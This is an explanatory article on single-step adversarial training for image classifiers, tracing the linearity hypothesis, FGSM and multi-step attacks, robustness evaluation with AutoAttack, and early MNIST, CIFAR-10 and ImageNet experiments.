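# Single-step adversarial training: the linearity hypothesis, how the method fails, and why multi-step training worked

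## Adversarial examples and how resistance to them is measured

Single-step adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. For each training image, an algorithm calculates once how to shift the pixels to make the classifier do worse, and the classifier then learns from the shifted image under its original label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and theorized that classifiers are so easy to fool because they respond too linearly to their inputs. The first results looked good, but researchers then fooled the trained networks with attacks that took several small steps instead of one. Training on those multi-step attacks became the standard, although it takes many times as much computation. Since 2019 researchers have returned to single-step training and have encountered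 an odd failure in which a network abruptly loses its resistance partway through training.

### Tiny changes that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network assign l to x + r, with every pixel staying in its legal range. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum instead:

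c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the network's answer toward the wrong label. They minimized this objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimizer that needs many gradient evaluations per run, and searched over values of c for the smallest perturbation that still produced the wrong label. Solving a separate optimization problem for each image was slow, but it found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the altered pictures looked identical to the originals.

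The altered images often fooled other networks too. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations computed for a network trained on one half made a network trained on the other half err about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for random noise of the same size. When they magnified the perturbations to an average change of a tenth of the pixel range, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of the digits. The two networks had no training images in common, so the perturbations can't just exploit a quirk of one network's training data.

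### The input gradient and the budget

Attacks faster than L-BFGS rely on the gradient of the loss, which any training software can already compute. The loss is written L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. It is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In ordinary training, the software computes the gradient of L with respect to θ, which lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, while the images stay fixed.

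An attacker instead treats the weights as fixed and optimizes over the input, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. This requires the input gradient, the gradient of L with respect to x, which backpropagation also computes. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the input gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly, and the attacker moves each value in whichever direction raises the loss.

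A gradient describes the loss only in an infinitesimally small neighborhood of the image. Whether it still points in the right direction after a step of realistic size depends on how curved the loss is, which the gradient doesn't measure.

Most of this literature limits the attacker to the ℓ∞ ball, the set of all images that differ from the original by at most ε in every pixel, where ε is called the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower all the values at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. (Older papers often write this as "ε = 8".) Geometrically, the "ball" is a cube, and for a 32-by-32 color image it has 2 to the power 3,072 corners, too many to try them all.

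The usual budget depends on the dataset. It is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes, and often 4/255 for ImageNet. For MNIST, people go as high as 0.3 of the full range, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 and defended it by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white and that people can easily read the altered ones. The ball is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for "a person would see the same thing", since a slightly rotated picture can fall far outside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ball throughout *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* but called for broader notions of similarity.

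### Kinds of attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and computes gradients on the model itself. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, is the standard single-step attack. It computes one input gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. A multi-step attack takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each position. The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image back into the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. The extra steps would gain nothing if the loss were exactly linear inside the ball, and they help more the more the gradient changes direction between steps.

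An attacker without access to a model can compute adversarial examples on another model and try them on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, adversarial examples for one network often fool others. Transfer attacks are a realistic threat but an unreliable measure of resistance, because their success depends on how similar the two models are. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) described a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although a stronger attack could fool it on every image.

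### Why a robust accuracy needs an attack beside it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered each one. Researchers report the two side by side, but they are very different kinds of measurement, since robust accuracy also depends on the attack used.

An attack can prove that a model fails on an image by finding one misclassified point in the ball, but it can't prove that the model is robust there, because it checks only a few of the points. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound may be very loose. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that a model can score well either because it has few adversarial examples nearby or because it has many that the attack fails to find. They defined a model's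 "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack reaches.

Defenses were often far less accurate under stronger attacks than first reported. Uesato and colleagues used several such attacks, including one that needs no gradients and instead estimates slopes from random trial changes. They cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A denoising defense for ImageNet fell from 75% to 0% at 2/255. The multi-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues stayed at about 47%. Results across the field roughly followed this pattern, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) stated that most papers proposing defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect.

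Some defenses seemed more robust than they were because their developers tested them with badly tuned attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings to reduce the need for tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and maximize different losses. FAB searches for the nearest misclassified point. Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks fools the model on it.

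AutoAttack uses four attacks because a single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, if a network gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and a gradient attack has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Dividing the model's raw output scores by a constant doesn't change any of its decisions, but it turned PGD from a nearly useless test into a decent one. The model had 79.67% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy version of their attack and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

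They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, excluding defenses with built-in randomness. In all but one case it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Results from AutoAttack's four attacks differed most for a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy was 89.48% under one attack, 35.82% under another, and 0.00% under the remaining two. For the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, the four figures ranged from 44.28% to 53.10%, and AutoAttack's combined figure was 44.04%. Some spread is therefore normal even for a model whose robustness is real, but reporting only the highest figure would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by about nine percentage points.

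AutoAttack became the common test of adversarial robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable one.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test that any new defense should pass. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, lists models whose accuracy drops further under a tailored attack. One model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on adversarial examples transferred from the model it was built on, and another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

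On the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy has 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry in April 2026 had 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the results of 98 robust models from the same leaderboard and found 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% clean accuracy. The clean figure was about 7.6 points below what ordinary training gives on the same or similar architectures, so the robust models were less accurate even without an attack.

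### Training against the worst case

If the aim is a network that classifies correctly everywhere in the ball, one can write that aim down and train for it. Mądry and colleagues gave the formulation that most later work uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε keeps it inside the ball, and E is the average over images and their labels. For the current weights, the inner maximization finds the perturbation that increases the loss most on each image, which is also what a white-box attack looks for. The outer minimization finds weights that keep the average loss low under these perturbations.

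For each batch of images, adversarial training attacks the images using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. The attack has to be recomputed for each batch because adversarial examples made for earlier weights may not fool the updated network. The update step is based on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary weight gradient taken at the worst-case input. The theorem's conditions don't hold for deep networks, and nobody can find the exact worst-case input for them, but the method still works rather well.

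Adversarial training then depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem and how much computation it takes. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with a single-step attack therefore takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training with a ten-step attack roughly eleven times as much. Saving computation with fewer steps is risky because the outer minimization only lowers the loss at the points the attack finds. A network can achieve that by becoming robust or by making its loss hard for that particular attack to maximize, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

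### Two early explanations

By the end of 2014 there were two conflicting accounts of why adversarial examples exist, although Szegedy and Goodfellow had coauthored both papers. In the 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets so rare that random sampling almost never hits one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near practically every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues took such accounts to mean that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, with a function so contorted that its answer flips at isolated spots. As a remedy, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. They also suggested penalizing layers that can amplify small changes. But finding examples with L-BFGS took too much computation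 for them to take the training very far. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, so that many tiny changes in a consistent direction add up, and adversarial examples fill broad regions that can be found with one gradient. Their remedy was to train on single-step examples, generated afresh at every update.

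## 2014: the linear explanation and training on single-step attacks

### Many small changes that add up

The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues begins with a model much simpler than a neural network. A linear classifier multiplies every input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total (its score) is positive or negative. If x is the list of an image's n pixel values and w is the list of n weights, the score is the dot product w·x. There is usually a constant added on, which makes no difference here. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ:

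w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε and wants the highest possible score. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose each change separately: up by ε where the weight is positive, down by ε where it is negative. That gives δ = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. (The paper prints this formula without the ε, but its next step includes it.) Every term of w·δ is now positive, and the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum, ‖w‖₁, is the ℓ1 norm of w. If the mean absolute weight is m, then

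w·δ = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

The number of values n grows with the size of the image, but the budget ε does not depend on it. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, has n = 150,528 values. If m = 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by one level out of 255, which nobody can see, the score moves by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. In a classifier that turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of that size can raise the probability of a class from 5% to 95%.

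Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel independently goes up or down by ε with equal probability, the terms mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and if all the weights have equal size, its standard deviation is εm√n, or about 0.015. The attack changes the score √n times as much as typical noise does, which is 388 times here. This explains how a network can be robust to random noise and still fail on a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

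*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2015) gives a small example with ten inputs between −4 and 5, ten weights that are all +1 or −1, and a score of −3, which gives class 1 a probability of 5%. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score and raises the probability to 88%. With only ten inputs, the changes have to be fairly large. Karpathy also trained a linear classifier on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and could push a picture into almost any class by adding a fraction of that class's weights to it. The attack worked without a deep network, though the classifier wasn't hard to fool, since it was right on only about 3% of images to begin with.

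### Does the effect grow with the number of pixels?

The attack's shift in the score, εmn, grows in direct proportion to n, which seems to imply that larger images are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score w·x grows with n too. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ratio between the shift and the score stays constant, so larger images are no easier to attack. They tested this by classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, which gave more than 50 times as many inputs. At both sizes, making a linear classifier fail on 99% of the digits took a typical change per pixel of about 0.16 of the range.

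They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker has to turn the right half gray to change its answer, and a person would then change their answer too. So linearity and a large n aren't enough to produce adversarial examples. The classifier must also put weight on things that people don't notice, and the dot-product argument doesn't explain why it would.

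The enlargement test is less conclusive than the black-and-white example, because stretching a digit adds pixels without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose across a range of deep networks. They did not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

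Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the formula itself in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers normally start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, so that sums over many inputs don't become too large. The mean weight m therefore shrinks as n grows, and the shift εmn grows only like √n. With 150,528 inputs, a typical starting weight would be about 0.0026 instead of 0.01, and a one-level change would move the score by about 1.5 instead of 5.9. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for almost all common architectures at the start of training, and their experiments found that it persisted afterward unless they regularized the networks strongly. It seems right to say that vulnerability tends to grow with input size, but more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues had estimated, and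 partly because of how people set up networks.

### From a linear classifier to the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a linear function of its input, is close enough to one for the linear explanation to apply, because designers have made networks behave linearly so that they are easy to train. If this is right, that linear behavior also makes networks easy to fool. The popular rectified linear unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit, the kind in most of their experiments, outputs the largest of several linear functions. Both are linear except at a few kinks. Sigmoid units curve and flatten out, but practitioners tune them to stay mostly in their nearly linear middle range.

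The attack follows in two lines. Let g be the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). Near x, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

This contains the same dot product as before, with g in place of w. The best perturbation within the budget is therefore

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. That is FGSM, and it lands on a corner of the ℓ∞ ball (unless some entries of the gradient are exactly zero).

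In the best-known demonstration, an invisible change with ε = 0.007 made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classify a panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, gives the network's confidence as 60% for the panda and 99% for the gibbon. On the MNIST test set with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a shallow linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the digits and a maxout network misclassify 89.4%, with the maxout network averaging 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1, but this ε applies to rescaled pixel values and isn't comparable with the usual 8/255.

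Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are too linear. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one step will fool a network whenever the loss at the end of the step is high enough, even if it didn't rise in a straight line. As more direct evidence, they moved a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten class scores. The scores formed visibly straight segments, and the same wrong answers held over long stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny scattered pockets. But the plot covered one image on one network, and Goodfellow described a similar plot, for a picture of a car, as showing linear behavior "far from the data", whereas the attack takes place close to it. Later results are mixed. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear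 Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, while Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in 2021 that networks with random weights have adversarial examples because they are locally close to linear.

Under the linear view, adversarial examples also transfer between models because networks trained on the same task all end up resembling the same linear classifier. A direction that fools one network should then fool the others, and they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for a maxout network on the shallow linear classifier and on a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly nonlinear because it responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Among examples that fooled both the maxout network and the model being compared with it, the linear classifier gave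 the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

FGSM made the RBF network misclassify 55.4% of the MNIST digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that nonlinear models can resist the attack, and tried to build deeper ones on the same principle. Every version that was nonlinear enough to resist had a high error on its training data. They hoped that better optimization methods would make such models trainable.

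None of this has settled why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that there was still no consensus on the mechanism, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list linearity as one proposal among several before adding their own. (Theirs is that the set of images a network confidently assigns to any one class fills nearly all the dimensions of image space, so every image is close to every class.)

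### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

There is one model for which FGSM involves no approximation. Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, which it is convenient to label y = +1 and y = −1. Its training loss is

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss falls toward zero as the margin grows. The input gradient is always a negative multiple of y·w, so its signs are −y·sign(w) at every x. A hundred small attack steps would therefore all move toward the same corner of the ball. FGSM reaches that corner in one step, and no other permitted change increases the loss more.

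At that corner the image is x − εy·sign(w). Putting this into the margin, and using the fact that y² = 1, gives y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁. The attack takes the same amount off every image's margin. Training on attacked images therefore means minimizing the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula in the 2014 paper mistakenly multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. As written, it would reward large weights for one of the two classes. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) traced the error to a label missing from the gradient, and current theory starts from the corrected form.

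The new term looks like a familiar technique called L1 weight decay, which discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the loss:

ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

Weight decay applies the same pressure λ to shrink ‖w‖₁ however well the classifier is doing. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside ζ, so the pressure from each image is ε multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the image's margin. If ε‖w‖₁ is 3, an image with a margin of 0 contributes 0.95ε, one with a margin of 3 contributes 0.5ε, and one with a margin of 10 contributes less than 0.001ε. Once the classifier can easily withstand the attack on an image, that image adds almost no pressure to shrink the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference, and called weight decay the more pessimistic method because its penalty stays the same however large the margins become.

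They thought weight decay overestimated the damage from an attack even more for deep networks and for tasks with many classes. It treats each output as if an attacker could push it to its worst value independently, but a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights at once. With a maxout network on MNIST, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network stayed above 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

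Galloway and colleagues returned to logistic regression on the 3s and 7s and found that weight decay could help a linear model a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported no experiment with weight decay on this task. Their ordinary classifier in 2014 had 1.6% error on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. With strong L1 weight decay, Galloway and colleagues reduced the error under attack to 43%, while error on clean digits rose to about 4%. They also found that the adversarial penalty did not disappear as Goodfellow and colleagues had described. At ε = 0.25 most margins remained too small, so ζ stayed in the region where it is nearly a straight line and a penalty inside it acts just like a penalty outside it. Training kept shrinking the weights until few of them had much effect. The resulting classifier was right on about 96% of clean digits and 71% under FGSM, but an attacker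 could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to their maximum value.

The 2014 paper warned that the penalty might not fade, and that adversarial training would only make an underfitting model worse. When the data are easy enough, the penalty does fade, but it still affects which classifier training finds. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied the case in which some linear classifier can classify every training image correctly under every permitted perturbation. They proved that gradient descent then brings the adversarial loss toward zero, and that the weights converge to the direction with the largest worst-case margin. Ordinary training converges to the direction with the largest margin on the clean images, which is generally a different classifier.

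### Why deep networks looked curable

If linearity causes adversarial vulnerability, a linear classifier can't be made resistant. Its slope is the same everywhere, so making it flat around the training images makes it flat everywhere, and it then gives every image the same answer. A deep network can in principle be flat around each training image and steep in between. Goodfellow and colleagues based this claim on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes if the layer has enough units. They thought critics were somewhat mistaken to single out deep networks as vulnerable, since shallow linear models were the ones that couldn't be made resistant.

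The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. Ordinary training never asks for one, because its loss depends on the network's answers at the training images and nowhere else. So they added the request to the loss:

α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on the FGSM image made from it with the current weights. Goodfellow et al. set α = 0.5, found that it worked, and didn't try other values.

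When ε is small, the loss on the attacked image is about L + ε‖g‖₁, where g is again the input gradient, and averaging it with the clean loss gives L + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out, half-clean, half-FGSM training is to a first approximation ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. In logistic regression the gradient is tied to the weights, so the penalty weakens the whole classifier. A deep network can make its gradient small near the training images and keep it large elsewhere, which is the local stability that Goodfellow and colleagues wanted. But the penalty applies to the gradient at the image itself. A small gradient there guarantees a small loss across the ball only if the gradient doesn't change much within it, which is a strong assumption at ε = 0.25.

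Adding random noise to the training images probably wouldn't give the same stability, because random noise usually changes a dot product much less than the worst perturbation of the same size. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so for a linear score with equal weights, random ±ε noise typically has 1/28 of the worst perturbation's effect. Half the time, the noise makes the image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search for the few noisy versions of an image that are hard for the network to classify, so that it trains on those instead of all the others.

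### The MNIST experiments

All of their main results come from maxout networks trained on a version of MNIST that gives the network no information about which pixels are neighbors. They trained the networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. Adversarial training reduced the test error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000 digits.

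They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, to give it more capacity to fit the attacked digits. They also began using the error on attacked validation digits to decide when to stop training, because it was still changing when the error on clean ones had leveled off. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had 1.14% error. With adversarial training, four of five runs ended at 0.77% and the fifth at 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. That average was the best published figure for that version of MNIST, although they noted that it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier method's 0.79%.

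The paper treats resistance to attack almost as a side benefit, though a modern reader would probably care more about it. The error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control experiments replaced the FGSM step with random noise of the same maximum size, one moving each pixel up or down by exactly ε and the other drawing each pixel's change uniformly from between −ε and ε.

| Training | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
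|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, exactly ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Half clean, half FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The noise controls are the most convincing part of the experiment because they had the same limit on perturbation size as adversarial training, differed only in how they chose the direction, and gave almost no robustness. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks did no better, leaving 91.1% error when the attack targeted the whole group. Goodfellow later listed weight decay, noise and model averaging among the standard techniques that had failed, and called deep learning with adversarial training the most resistant technique he and his colleagues had studied so far.

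### Warnings in the same results

The trained network still misclassified nearly one in five attacked digits, with an average confidence of 81.4% in those mistakes. Training had reduced the number of errors, but the network's confidence in the remaining ones was almost as high as before. An RBF network's confidence, by contrast, drops on unfamiliar inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained network on FGSM examples made on the original, undefended network. It misclassified 19.6% of them, compared with 17.9% of the FGSM examples made on the trained network itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has to work from a substitute, since the first attacker could use the substitute too. If examples from the substitute fool the network more often, the network's own gradient isn't leading FGSM to the worst perturbation in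 the ball. The gap was only 1.7 percentage points, and the paper reported the 19.6% error rate simply as a sign of greater robustness. In 2017 other researchers found much larger gaps of this kind and recognized them as a symptom of misleading gradients.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbing the hidden layers instead of the input. Networks whose hidden units had no upper limit learned very large activations, which made a change of size ε negligible by comparison. The loss went down, but the networks became no more robust to disturbances of any meaningful size. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to perturb the input, where the pixel range is fixed.

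Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a further difficulty with the sign function. When the weights change slightly, most entries of the input gradient keep their signs, so most of the FGSM perturbation stays the same. When an entry crosses zero, the perturbation to its pixel jumps by 2ε. Because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, gradient descent treats the perturbation as fixed. It corrects the network's output on the current attacked image without any information about how the next attack will differ. This hardly matters in logistic regression, where FGSM finds the true worst case and Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbation as fixed. In a deep network, FGSM may miss the worst case, so that justification may not hold. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried smoother attacks that let training account for the attacker's response, such as adding a scaled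 copy of the gradient, but these improved the clean error much less, which they suspected was because the examples were too easy.

Every robustness figure in the paper comes from FGSM, the attack used in training. Nobody tested the trained network with an attack that takes several smaller steps. For the original network, the linear explanation gave little reason to do so, because if the loss is nearly linear inside the ball, one step already finds the worst point. But the training was meant to make the network less linear around its training images, and the more it succeeded, the less reason there was to trust a single step to find the worst point.

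## 2015 to 2016: ImageNet, label leaking and defeat by iterative attacks

### Single-step training as robust optimization

Goodfellow and colleagues had built adversarial training by adding a second term to the ordinary loss. In November 2015, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban) instead proposed finding weights that keep the loss low on the most damaging permitted version of each training image. This is the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues later made standard.

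Shaham and colleagues took the idea from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics for problems with imprecise data. It assigns each data point a set of possible true values and seeks a solution that holds up under the worst of them. For an image classifier, that set is a ball around the image. A long search for the worst point at every update would be too slow, so they took one step based on a linear approximation of the loss. The shape of the ball determines the step. In an ℓ∞ ball, the step is FGSM. In an ℓ2 ball, which limits the overall length of the perturbation, it follows the gradient. In an ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, which was sometimes enough to fool an MNIST network.

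Huang et al. and Shaham et al. both trained only on attacked images, whereas the 2014 method used an even mix of clean and attacked images. Huang et al. also proved a result like Danskin's theorem, which justifies this training if the attack has found the worst input. Both groups' attacks took a single step based on a linear approximation.

The tests relied on the same approximation. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 adversarial MNIST digits that all fooled an ordinary network. The network they trained with the ℓ∞ step classified 79.96% of them correctly. The figure was 65.01% for 1,712 such images from CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose slightly on both datasets. They then attacked the trained networks with FGSM, using those networks' own gradients, and again found them more resistant than the ordinary ones. They mentioned projected gradient descent as a general-purpose option but reported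 no experiment with it.

Huang and colleagues tested three attacks, all of which used gradients at the clean image only. The strongest treated the network's class probabilities as linear, calculated the shortest step to each wrong class, and moved the image toward the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an ordinary network had 41.0% accuracy under this attack, one trained by the 2014 method had 73.4%, and one trained by the new method had 75.0%. Adding batch normalization, which speeds up training by rescaling the signals inside a network according to their average and spread over the current batch, raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.8% without any adversarial examples. Batch normalization has no obvious connection with robustness, so this result is probably better evidence that the attacks were weak than that the network was robust.

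### An early warning from a stronger attack

The same month, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) tested adversarial training with a multi-step attack, also called DeepFool. The attack treats the classifier as linear around the current image, applies the smallest perturbation that would change the linear version's prediction, and repeats from the new image until the real classifier's prediction changes. It usually needed fewer than three rounds. The paper measured robustness as the average length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image. For one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's length and FGSM's averaged 12%.

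They took four trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and trained each for five more epochs on adversarial images only. Training on DeepFool images made the networks more robust, by about 50% on MNIST. Training on FGSM images made some of them less robust and raised the error of all four on clean test images. Error rose from 1% to 4.4% for a convolutional MNIST network and from 11.5% to 21.2% for the better CIFAR-10 network.

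Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the loss of robustness on the size of the FGSM perturbations. They had set ε high enough to fool each network on 90% of images, and a change that large can turn a handwritten 1 into something like a 7. To check, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations, and training on those also made a network less robust. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence against oversized perturbations. It doesn't contradict the 2014 results because, as the team noted, those came from training on clean and attacked images together from the start.

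Their other finding has held up better. They trained the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images again, more gently, and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed the loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass.

### Scaling up to ImageNet

All of this work used small images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on the full ImageNet dataset. They trained it on 50 machines, each handling 32 images at a time, for about 150,000 updates.

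For most experiments they replaced FGSM with a different single step. ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, and an attack that only lowers the score of the correct one tends to produce dull mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. In a paper from July of that year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had instead aimed at the class that the network considers least likely for the image, so that a dog might become an airplane. With y_LL for that class, the single-step version is

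x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the wrong class. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, which turned out to matter.

Batch normalization shaped the rest of the recipe. Because it computes its averages over a batch, Kurakin and colleagues found it important for each batch to contain both clean and attacked images. Out of every m = 32 images they attacked k = 16, using the current weights, and put the attacked versions in place of the originals. The loss was

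[ Σ L(clean images) + λ·Σ L(attacked images) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

with λ = 0.3. The attacked half of the batch therefore had only 23% of the total weight, compared with 50% in 2014. Attacking more than half of each batch hardly improved accuracy under attack and cost accuracy on clean images, which fell from 77.6% with 16 attacked images to 76.3% with all 32.

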